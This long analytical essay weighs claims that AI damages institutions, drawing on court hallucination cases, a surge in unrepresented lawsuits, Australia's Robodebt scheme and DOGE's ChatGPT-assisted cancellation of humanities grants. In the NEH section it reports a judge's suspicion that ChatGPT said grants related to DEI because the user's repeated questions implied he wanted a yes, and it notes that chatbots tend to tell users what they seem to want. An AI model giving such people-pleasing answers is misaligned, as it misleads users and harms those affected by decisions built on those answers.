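AI begins to damage expertise when it looks good enough to replace a person's judgement. Managers cut staff, and newcomers no longer learn what their predecessors knew. If the AI is right, the remaining staff lose skill and standing, and the institution loses its usual way of keeping its knowledge up to date. If it is wrong, someone has to find and fix the errors before they spread. Hartzog and Silbey conclude that the institution loses either way. By this reasoning, a more accurate system would not solve the problem, because it would only replace the harm from errors with harm from lost skills.

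They also say that AI short-circuits decisions, meaning that it removes the moments when somebody might stop and object. Suppose an insurer lets a program decide which medical bills to pay. The patient learns that she owes more, but not why, and the people who wrote the software have in effect chosen the rule. Their example of a person who did object is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to pass on a computer's false warning of American missiles. In *Slopworld 2035*, the early-warning system had nobody to object in this way.

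The charge that AI isolates people is the vaguest. People who ask a flattering chatbot instead of a colleague get less practice at settling disagreements, and institutions depend on that practice. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it. Of the workers who had received some, 54% came to see the sender as less creative and 42% as less trustworthy. But the survey measures annoyance with bad AI work, so it is poor evidence that good AI work isolates people.

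The argument is most persuasive about the law. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a demand for $100,000 in back taxes that nobody at the tax office can explain, because an AI system produced it and everyone assumes the system makes no mistakes. Even if the demand is correct, the taxpayer cannot argue with it or tell whether her neighbour would have received the same one. Criminal sentencing adds another difficulty, because a judge may have to decide whether a defendant has taken responsibility for what he did, which depends on his own story rather than on averages.

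### Compared with what?

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, published a response in January 2026. According to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he mainly objects that Hartzog and Silbey never say what they are comparing AI with. They seem to have in mind universities devoted to free inquiry and courts that hold the powerful to account, but real ones often fall short of that.

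Perlman thinks this affects their discussion of every institution, because in each case they either overstate the risk or leave out a possible benefit. They admit that institutions were fragile before AI, but he wants them to ask how bad the existing problems are and whether AI could ease some of them. For example, a chatbot may give flawed advice to a tenant facing eviction. A competent lawyer would give better advice, but if she can't afford one, her alternative is no advice at all. He therefore recommends judging each use of AI separately, and he regards any confident forecast, pessimistic or optimistic, as a simplification.

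Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for the online law journal Jotwell in April 2026, noted that law school deans have reasons to be keen on AI and that Perlman drafted his text with the chatbot Claude. Horwitz sees a disagreement about method. Perlman weighs harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey treat the threat as so grave and irreversible that caution must come first. Horwitz finds the question "compared with what?" somewhat beside the point, because he thinks the great merit of Hartzog and Silbey's essay is that it asks what AI does to the roles and rules that hold an institution together.

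Perlman's question deserves more weight than that. The claim that AI destroys courts implies that they would be better off without it, and judging that requires some idea of how they would otherwise fare. Arguments for caution need the same comparison, because leaving the courts as they are isn't safe for people who can't get access to them.

Horwitz doubts that AI started the decline of institutions, because people were losing respect for institutional roles well before chatbots. In 2020, for instance, reporters at the New York Times revolted against the editor of its opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher gave in. Horwitz thinks AI is speeding up a decline that was already under way.

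### Would the argument condemn the typewriter?

Jotwell's review also raises the objection that journalism survived the change from typewriters and metal type to computers. Other office technology has also taken away skills or human contact without destroying the institutions that used it. The pocket calculator weakened mental arithmetic, and legal databases meant that lawyers no longer needed to master the printed digests they had used to look up cases. Standard forms removed occasions for judgement, and email replaced conversations.

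So the argument about expertise proves too much unless the lost skill is one the institution can't do without. The claim that institutions lose either way also counts the harm done when AI is right but ignores the benefits to people. If a program reads X-rays better than radiologists do, we have to weigh the patients' better health against the radiologists' lost practice. Some of the supporting claims also look weaker now. Hartzog and Silbey wrote that AI can only look backwards and rarely produces truly original ideas, less than a year before the mathematician Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude.

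The argument about decisions survives the test much better, because earlier tools such as typewriters did not choose prison sentences. A court owes the losing side reasons it can challenge, even when the verdict is correct, so more accurate software would not remove that duty. But the same objection would apply to a secret formula on a sheet of paper, so the harm comes from secrecy and the lack of any appeal. A judge who uses AI to find relevant cases, then reads them and writes her own reasons, does not cause this harm.

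Hartzog and Silbey limit their claim to AI as companies currently design it. In an interview on the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed the case for building special tools for particular institutions. That idea is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with calling AI a death sentence for institutions.

### How an invented case gets into court

Courts are a good place to test the argument because judges publish their decisions, including those about AI errors. Lawyers usually rely on earlier rulings, which they cite by party names, volume, page, court and year. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next. Since citations follow a few fixed patterns, it can produce a correctly formatted citation for a case that never existed.

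The best-known example is Mata v. Avianca. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Many lawyers have since learned to distrust ChatGPT, but invented cases also reach courts in less obvious ways. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about such material, describes how Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, found some with AI and gave them to his lawyer, who filed them. In 2026 a senior English prosecutor cited an invented case in the High Court. It apparently came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

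Specialised research tools that look up real cases before answering also give false or unsupported answers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found such answers in 17% to 33% of tests. Newer versions of the tools may do better.

Catching an invented case is slow because it is harder to show that a case doesn't exist than to find one that does. Charlotin quotes a federal court in Kansas that looked up a case's number in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found nothing. The court also searched the federal courts' own filing system for the two parties. It noticed that the docket number had three digits, when numbers in that district have at least four, and that no judge there had the initials in the citation. It then held a hearing, at which the lawyer apologised and promised to repay both sides' costs.

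The opposing lawyer will often spot a fake before the judge does. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge and her clerks may be the only people who check.

Courts sometimes fail to catch false material. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had relied on rulings that did not exist. That October, Senator Chuck Grassley released letters in which two federal judges, Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi, admitted that their staff had used AI to draft orders full of errors, which both judges had already withdrawn. These cases are better evidence of harm to an institution than any number of bad briefs, because the false material got past the people whose job was to stop it.

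### How common it is, and what it costs the lawyers

Charlotin had found 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The most detailed breakdown is by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, and covers the 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. Of these, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. About 20 entries named neither, and these include judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses. Recorded errors by judges are therefore rare, though their mistakes may also be less likely to come to light.

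Penalties for lawyers vary widely. Of the 587 entries, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral for discipline, and 158 with a monetary penalty. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon case in which the lawyers deleted the fake rulings from their brief but kept the legal claims that rested on them. The judge called this a cover-up. Several courts have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyer had admitted the problem promptly. People without lawyers tend to receive lighter penalties, and one in Hawaii paid $100.

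Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who submit fake citations still win because they were right about the law (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026). By then, the other side has paid someone to search for rulings that don't exist.

Charlotin includes only decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI, so nobody knows how many fakes went unnoticed. Other lists use looser criteria. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) describes one that included a Nebraska criminal appeal that cited two fictitious rulings, although the lawyer denied using AI and the court never established where the rulings came from.

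The problem may also be shrinking. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin may still find more cases from the autumn. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and doesn't consider invented citations a major problem.

Opponents who check, judges who must give reasons, appeal courts and disciplinary bodies have caught the errors, so none of this looks like a death sentence. Hartzog and Silbey value these kinds of roles. However, courts are a limited test of their argument because AI has come in mostly through the people who file papers. Judges still make the decisions, so the courts have not yet faced anything like the unexplained tax demand on a large scale.

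### More people sue without a lawyer

The number of lawsuits is a better measure of AI's effect on the courts than the number of fake citations. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) begins with Clarkesworld, the magazine that closed to submissions in 2023. A federal court can't close to new cases, and it can't hire more judges because only Congress can create the posts.

Shah and Levy examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since 2005, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers had brought roughly 11% of these cases for about two decades, but their share reached 16.8% in the 2025 financial year. It grew in areas where a plaintiff mainly has to tell a well-organised story, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. It hardly grew in patent and securities fraud cases, which need sustained expertise.

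They also ran an AI detector on a random sample of 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain the rise.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found almost the same figures in about 2.8 million cases. Before ChatGPT, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and afterwards it rose by about 3, as one would expect if people gradually discovered a new tool. Neither study proves that AI caused the increase, because everyone got access to it at the same time and there is no comparison group, but the pattern is hard to explain without AI.

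Cohen-Sasson counted an average of 36,697 new civil cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 37,765 after it, an increase of only 3%. Cases brought without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases brought with one fell slightly. The extra burden comes from the cases without lawyers, because judges have to read those complaints generously and often guide litigants through the procedure.

Those cases have also become busier. Shah and Levy counted the entries these cases added to court records in their first 180 days. Each entry, such as a motion, reply or order, takes up the court's time. By the spring of 2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before ChatGPT. Shah and Levy did not find that the cases end any sooner.

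### Do these people fare better?

Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that look AI-written with others filed in the same period. The measure of AI writing combines even sentence length, a varied vocabulary and words that language models overuse. The flagged complaints contained more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per thousand words against 4.4 for the rest, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. More of the flagged cases also ended before the defendant had replied.

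Few plaintiffs in either group won. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs with flagged complaints won 6.4% and the rest won 8.4%. The first figure is based on only three wins in 47 cases, far too few to show a real difference.

This doesn't mean that AI ruined anyone's case. Some of the flagged complaints were probably written without AI, since the measure also flagged some filed before ChatGPT was released. The people who filed them were more often suing for the first time, and AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to sue. Many recent cases are still open. The comparison also misses the people Perlman has in mind, who would not have sued without AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* reads Shah and Levy's data more hopefully, as a hint that AI helps people get to court without a lawyer and perhaps win.

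More people would succeed even if the success rate stayed the same. Suppose 2% of people without lawyers get what they sued for, both before and after ChatGPT. With the quarterly numbers above, successes would rise from about 83 to 128. Another 45 people would get a remedy, and over 2,200 more would sue and get nothing. Each extra suit also takes up a judge's time, and a defendant may have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

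Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the 45 had at stake. Someone who keeps her house has gained a lot, and Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard has some value even to those who lose. But the poor may not be the main beneficiaries. As the number of plaintiffs without lawyers grew, the share of them who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%.

AI's errors fall heavily on the people it is supposed to help. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison (2025) quotes, calls it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many people who can't afford a lawyer. Yet in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin, who has read more of these cases than almost anyone, told Ochsner that AI has improved access to justice. They can both be right, since a chatbot may help one person write down a good claim and invent a ruling for another.

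The invented rulings are the easier part to fix. Hicks describes free tools that compare citations with real court records, and courts could run every new filing through one of them. That would save judges much of the work of checking citations. They would still have to read neat complaints that cite real cases but make hopeless claims, and better AI may well produce more of those.

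## Robodebt: a simple formula that raised unlawful debts in Australia

Hartzog and Silbey imagined a tax demand that nobody could explain. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government actually sent hundreds of thousands of such demands to people who had received welfare benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The scheme used no machine learning, and its software was far simpler than the chatbot that American officials later used to sort grants. The program divided a person's income by a number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. Because a clerk could have done this on a calculator, Robodebt is the clearest test of whether crude automation can do mass harm.

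### Twenty-six equal fortnights

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients regularly declared their earnings to the welfare agency, Centrelink. The tax office had its own income figures, but these usually covered a whole year. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a judgment in the class action over the scheme, describes how the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the period it covered. If the average was higher than the income someone had declared, the government concluded that it had overpaid them.

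Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. Her contract then ends, and from January to June she lives on benefits and truthfully declares no earnings. The tax office has only her total for the year, A$26,000, and dividing it by the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 a fortnight. Based on that average, Mia appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she spent on benefits.

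Under simplified benefit rules, Mia would receive A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would reduce her benefit by A$450, so the government demands A$450 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. ZDNet's *Federal Court approves AU$112m compensation in settlement for robo-debt failure* reports that debt notices also carried a 10% recovery fee, which brings the total to A$6,435, even though Mia owes nothing. The average also understates what she earned while she was working, but this doesn't offset the debt because she drew no benefits in those months.

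Now suppose Tom earns A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claims benefits from January and declares no income. He does owe A$5,850. His annual income is the same as Mia's, so their cases can't be distinguished from that figure alone. A more sophisticated program might have made better estimates from other information, but it would have needed their payslips to establish what each person owed.

Many benefit claimants do casual or seasonal work, so cases like Mia's are common. Students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

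### Who had to prove the debt

The government had compared benefit records with tax data for years before Robodebt. The older system flagged about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated roughly 20,000 of the most suspicious. Under Robodebt, a discrepancy was treated as a debt unless the person supplied evidence against it.

From mid-2016 software also calculated the debts and sent the notices. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the later public inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in either step. By the end of 2016 the system could issue about 20,000 notices a week, equal to the number of cases staff had previously investigated in a year.

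Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it. A critic in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* said the scheme effectively moved this burden from Centrelink to the people receiving benefits. Disproving a debt was hard because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and some debts were older than the records the tax office tells people to keep. Someone who had washed dishes for three months in 2011 might need payslips from a restaurant that no longer existed. The notices didn't explain when the overpayment had happened or how the government had calculated it. The government also passed debts to private collection agencies.

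A Senate committee said the scheme gave the department that ran Centrelink a conflict of interest, because the department recovered more money when people found it harder to prove their real income.

### What it took and what it paid back

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Murphy, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. On average, it claimed roughly A$4,070 per person and collected roughly A$1,970 from each person who paid. Some of these people, like Tom, may really have been overpaid. Under the court's declaration, a debt is invalid if the government relied only on averaged tax data and had no other evidence, such as proof of steady pay, whether or not the person had been overpaid.

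The scheme caused emotional as well as financial harm. People told the court about their distress and anxiety, and the shame of being taken for welfare cheats. One mother said her son had killed himself after the government demanded repayment of a debt she believed he did not owe.

The government's 2015 budget had predicted A$1.5 billion in savings from the scheme. By September 2019 it had spent A$606 million and recovered A$785 million, a gain of A$179 million. In 2020 it promised to cancel the averaged debts and refund what people had paid. The following year Justice Murphy approved a further A$112 million for about 394,000 people, mainly to compensate them for the time they had gone without their money. After legal costs, the payments averaged less than A$270 each.

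Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He preferred to believe it was a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy. The public inquiry later uncovered information that the 2021 settlement had not taken into account, and the victims' lawyers went back to court.

In June 2026 another judge approved a second settlement of A$548.5 million. About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to claim. The two settlements total A$660.5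 million, nearly four times the surplus of 2019.

The new payments were due before the end of 2026. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also planned a law to exempt them from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, the compensation could have counted as income and reduced recipients' benefits.

### Why it lasted four years

The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept basing debts solely on averages until November 2019.

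Government lawyers warned before the scheme started that the plan did not comply with the law, but their advice stayed in draft. At a hearing in 2022, the head of the inquiry, Catherine Holmes, asked a departmental lawyer whether officials just left unfavourable advice in draft, and the lawyer said yes. In 2018 the head of the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief lawyer, but the debts continued.

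Some officials also deceived people who might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, names two. In 2015, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled another department during work on the cabinet proposal. In 2017, Serena Wilson, a senior official in that other department, intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Ombudsman's report that year recommended clearer letters and more help with finding evidence, and the scheme continued.

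People who challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal could win. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous decisions at the tribunal's first level that rejected averaging. But the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions, and the department did not appeal to the higher level, where a ruling would have been public. A win therefore cleared one person's debt without giving others a ruling to cite. Whatever the department's motives, giving up one debt of A$4,000 cost it very little compared with the A$1.763 billion that a public ruling would have threatened.

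A legal aid organisation's test case brought the breakthrough in November 2019, when the government agreed to court orders that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. The class action also depended on outside help, from the law firm Gordon Legal, which took it on a no-win, no-fee basis. Otherwise the case would probably not have gone ahead, according to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of the judgment (2021).

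Robodebt therefore fits *Slopworld 2035* only in part. In titotal's story, people trust AI more than its ability warrants, whereas several Australian officials had good reasons to distrust the formula. The scheme survived because it brought in money and its critics inside government could not or did not stop it. This is closer to Kulveit and colleagues' concern about what a government does when it has a financial reason to ignore its citizens, although in this case the citizens eventually won.

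### The Royal Commission and what followed

A new government set up a Royal Commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, in August 2022. Commissioner Holmes delivered its findings in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words that Prime Minister Albanese repeated in his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. She found that averaging, as the scheme used it, gave inaccurate results and broke social security law. She also examined why the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator had not stopped it.

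The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, and many answer a particular failure:

- A person affected by an automated decision should have a clear way to get it reviewed and a plain explanation of how the process works. Independent experts should be able to inspect the rules and algorithms.
- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit such systems.
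- The agency should generally not pursue a debt while someone is disputing it, and a six-year limit on court action to recover debts should return.
- Officials should finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they haven't.
- The tribunal's successor should publish first-level decisions that matter for other cases.

Services Australia, the agency that now runs Centrelink, says the government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, in November 2023. The report has 56 numbered recommendations and one unnumbered recommendation, which would stop governments from keeping a document secret merely because it is a cabinet document.

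The government accepted the inquiry's recommendation on automated decisions, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* notes that the inquiry had asked it only to "consider" a legal framework for them. In March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), was still calling for stronger regulation of such decisions. The changes to budget procedure and to the way agencies deal with the Ombudsman have gone further, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission says they are in place and should be enough to prevent the kind of deception it found.

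In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney thinks the reforms protect individual rights better than before but do little about the deeper reasons why governments build such systems. That seems right, because a finance minister who needs savings will still be tempted to seek them from welfare debts.

Few individuals have faced serious consequences. The public service fined or demoted several officials but dismissed nobody. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people Holmes referred to it, but agreed to do so after its inspector criticised the commissioner's part in that decision. It cleared four of them, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister when the scheme began. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because their key admissions are not admissible in a criminal trial.

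*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports an unresolved complaint by a staff member who alleges that the agency mistreated her for taking part in the Royal Commission. If she is right, the agency has been punishing the sort of person who could warn it about the next faulty scheme.

### A right to object that few people could use

The Dutch childcare benefits affair involved more sophisticated software. During the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many to repay their whole childcare allowance, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small error on a form. A risk-scoring model trained on earlier cases helped choose which applications officials should examine, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials saw a high score without the reasons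 for it, and parents struggled to find out what they had done wrong. The ruinous repayments came from a strict reading of the law, which judges upheld for years, and not from the model. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021, while in Australia the opposition politician Bill Shorten (2021) complained that no minister had faced any sanction for Robodebt.

In both countries people had a formal right to object. Some Australians objected successfully, and others sent in payslips or bank statements that let officials work out a proper figure. But most people lost their agency in practice, because they didn't know what they were supposed to disprove, the evidence was old or missing, and the other side had lawyers and debt collectors.

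If Mia's letter had shown the calculation, A$26,000 divided by 26, and the agency had been required to prove the debt before collecting it, the formula would have been just as crude. But Mia would have seen the mistake at once and kept her money while the agency looked for evidence that didn't exist. If the agency had instead kept its unexplained letters and bought software that was right 95% of the time, far fewer people would have received a false demand. But about 21,650 of the 433,000 people would still have had to prove the software wrong without knowing how it had calculated their debt.

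## US officials who gave decisions to AI: grants, safety rules and targets

The officials behind Robodebt relied on simple division, but in March 2025 two American officials used ChatGPT, which can write a plausible reason for almost anything, to help them decide which research grants to cancel. Officials may follow a program like that because they trust it too much, or because it helps them quickly carry out and justify something they already wanted to do. Better AI would help officials who trust it too much, but it wouldn't save a grant that an official already meant to cancel.

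### Twenty-two days at the humanities endowment

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds work on subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Outside experts read the applications, staff make recommendations, a council that includes 26 private citizens reviews them, and the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never cancels a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, a senior official who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cases, and those he described involved recipients who had broken the terms.

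In the first three days of April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, federal judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to reconstruct how this happened.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to stop funding what he called gender ideology. NEH staff began the review by rating grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable" on these subjects. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh then took over from them. Both men came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting office that Trump had just created. They were in their twenties, and neither had ever worked in government, managed grants or judged humanities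 research.

Before he met anyone at the agency, Fox searched grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", and made lists called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 12 March, the day of the first meeting, Cavanaugh sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from the Biden years. About $322 million of the grant money was unspent, and Cavanaugh noted that the government could presumably take it back.

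### What Fox asked ChatGPT

NEH staff had marked many of the grants as having nothing to do with DEI, and Fox used ChatGPT to review these again. According to the American Historical Association's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief by some of the organisations and scholars who sued, he submitted 1,162 descriptions. With each one he asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no, add a factual explanation, keep the whole answer under 120 characters (roughly 20 words), and avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

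ChatGPT received only the short summary in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh didn't read the application or the staff's assessment either. Fox never told ChatGPT what he meant by DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term.

McMahon lists many of the grants for which ChatGPT answered yes, including these:

| Grant | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre of 1873, the worst anti-Black violence of its era | The event "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |
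| A film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust | It deals with gender-based violence and overlooked histories |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | It celebrates the architecture and culture of the Dutch colonial period |
| Digital copies of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It helps people understand Roman history and law |
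| A history of how the plastics industry got cities to change their building codes | The industry influenced city officials |

The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Almost any project about people relates to diversity "at all", and 20 words leave no room to consider whether the connection matters. The answer about plastics is harder to explain, and it also used one of the phrases Fox had forbidden.

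McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had answered yes because Fox's repeated requests implied that he wanted a yes. Chatbots do tend to give users the answers they seem to want, but that doesn't seem to fully explain the results. The final list of DEI grants had 1,057 entries, including those that NEH's own staff had flagged. If every yes went onto that list, ChatGPT must have answered no at least 105 times, and probably far more often.

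### How a yes became a cancelled grant

Fox combined ChatGPT's answers and the staff ratings in one list, with the reasons in a column headed "DEI Rationale". When McDonald received the list, he did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons. On 1 April he recommended continuing to fund projects if the stated reason made clear that they had no DEI component. He added that the decision was DOGE's, and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice.

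They also cancelled about 420 of the Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had flagged. They spared only about 40 grants in all, mostly for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. When lawyers later asked McDonald why certain grants had survived and similar ones had not, he couldn't tell them.

Fox sent out the notices himself, all with much the same text, from an email address outside the agency and with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. According to one version, the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's priorities and seriously breached its terms. The notice didn't identify those terms or mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar who wanted to object had nothing specific to answer. NEH staff could not help much either. Its chief information officer told one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that he hadn't realised it was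 happening.

The recipients and their organisations sued in May 2025, and the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. None showed how the government had chosen the grants. In December, Judge McMahon ordered it to complete the record, and it produced about 3,700 more documents, which revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT.

### Misplaced trust or a ready excuse

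There is some evidence that Fox and Cavanaugh relied too heavily on ChatGPT. They preferred its reading of a short summary to the judgement of staff whose job was to fund such work. The government couldn't name any grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason for cancelling it.

But DOGE followed ChatGPT's answers selectively, which suggests that it didn't fully trust the tool. When ChatGPT labelled a grant as related to DEI, DOGE treated the label as final. Cavanaugh testified that no such grant could go on the list of those to keep. Yet DOGE kept only about one in ten of the grants that both ChatGPT and the staff had cleared.

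More accurate answers would therefore have saved few grants. Suppose ChatGPT wrongly flagged 300 projects like the Dutch house. Without that error, they would have been among the unflagged grants, and DOGE would still have cancelled about 270 of them.

This makes it less obvious why DOGE needed ChatGPT. It cancelled about 420 grants without claiming that they involved DEI, so it could presumably have done the same with the rest. ChatGPT very quickly produced a written reason for each grant. If Fox and Cavanaugh had split the 1,162 grants, worked full time, and spent half an hour reading each application and writing a sentence about it, they would have needed more than seven weeks. The whole operation took 22 days, from the first meeting to the last notices.

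Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. Fox told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top", but Cavanaugh later admitted that this was just a tactic to hurry McDonald.

The evidence therefore supports speed and cover as explanations much better than misplaced trust. The cover was unusual because nobody told McDonald or the recipients that an impartial machine had assessed the grants. Instead, the reasons listed in the spreadsheet made it look like the result of a review. Government lawyers only began to shift responsibility to ChatGPT once the case was in court, and by then the reasons were doing the government more harm than good. McMahon found hundreds of cases in which ChatGPT had flagged a grant solely because it concerned a particular race, gender or other protected group. The scholars would have had a weaker case if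 a DOGE official had cancelled the same grants without giving reasons.

### The ruling

On 7 May 2026, McMahon declared the cancellations unlawful on three grounds:

- DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave that role to the agency's chair, and the president's own orders gave DOGE only the job of advising. Before the Supreme Court, government lawyers had themselves called DOGE's authority "purely advisory".
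- The cancellations violated freedom of speech. NEH grants pay for what scholars want to say, so the government may not withdraw them because it dislikes a viewpoint or because a previous administration made the award.
- They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment, because officials used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose grants. Fox testified that the Colfax documentary counted as DEI because "It's focused on a singular race".

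McMahon accepted that a new administration may prefer different subjects when it awards new grants, but she objected to taking back old ones for these reasons.

The government had argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. She pointed out that every lawyer caught with invented citations could have blamed the software, but that most had accepted their punishment.

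The judge mocked ChatGPT's answers about whales and fine metalwork at some length, but held that it made no legal difference whether its classifications were coherent. Better AI would not have solved the problem, because a perfect classifier would have picked out the disfavoured viewpoints more reliably, and cancelling those grants would have been just as unconstitutional. A blog post by the law firm Feldesman, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026), suggests that the ruling could help people challenge other agencies that used AI to find grants to cancel.

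### What the court could not give back

The government must withdraw the notices, and it may not use the cancellations as grounds for spending the money on something else. But McMahon did not order immediate payment or decide whether the recipients have a contractual right to the money.

The ruling could not restore the time that grantees had lost. Elizabeth Kadetsky, who teaches English at Pennsylvania State University, had won $60,000 from the NEH to write a book about a 1962 temple theft and the international antiquities trade. The NEH required her to take a year's leave from her job. Her grant was to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, a week before the ruling. Lee Jasperse of the University of Chicago lost a fellowship at a historical society because it depended on $30,000 from the NEH.

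The NEH is also weaker. The organisations had challenged its staff cuts and closed programmes, but McMahon dismissed those claims in 2025, partly because the organisations had no standing to bring them. After the 2026 ruling they were still calling for the return of the NEH's "staff, programs and capacity", according to the Miami Herald (2026). A restored grant is of limited use if the person who administered it has gone. DOGE had announced on social media that it had saved $163 million.

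### Safety rules in twenty minutes

The Department of Transportation wants to use AI to help write rules. Its rules help keep aircraft in the air, prevent gas pipeline explosions and stop trains carrying toxic cargo from derailing. A complicated rule can take months or years to write. The department has to propose it publicly, give reasons and consider public comments, and it has to send important drafts to a White House office for review. A court can later strike the rule down if the reasoning is poor.

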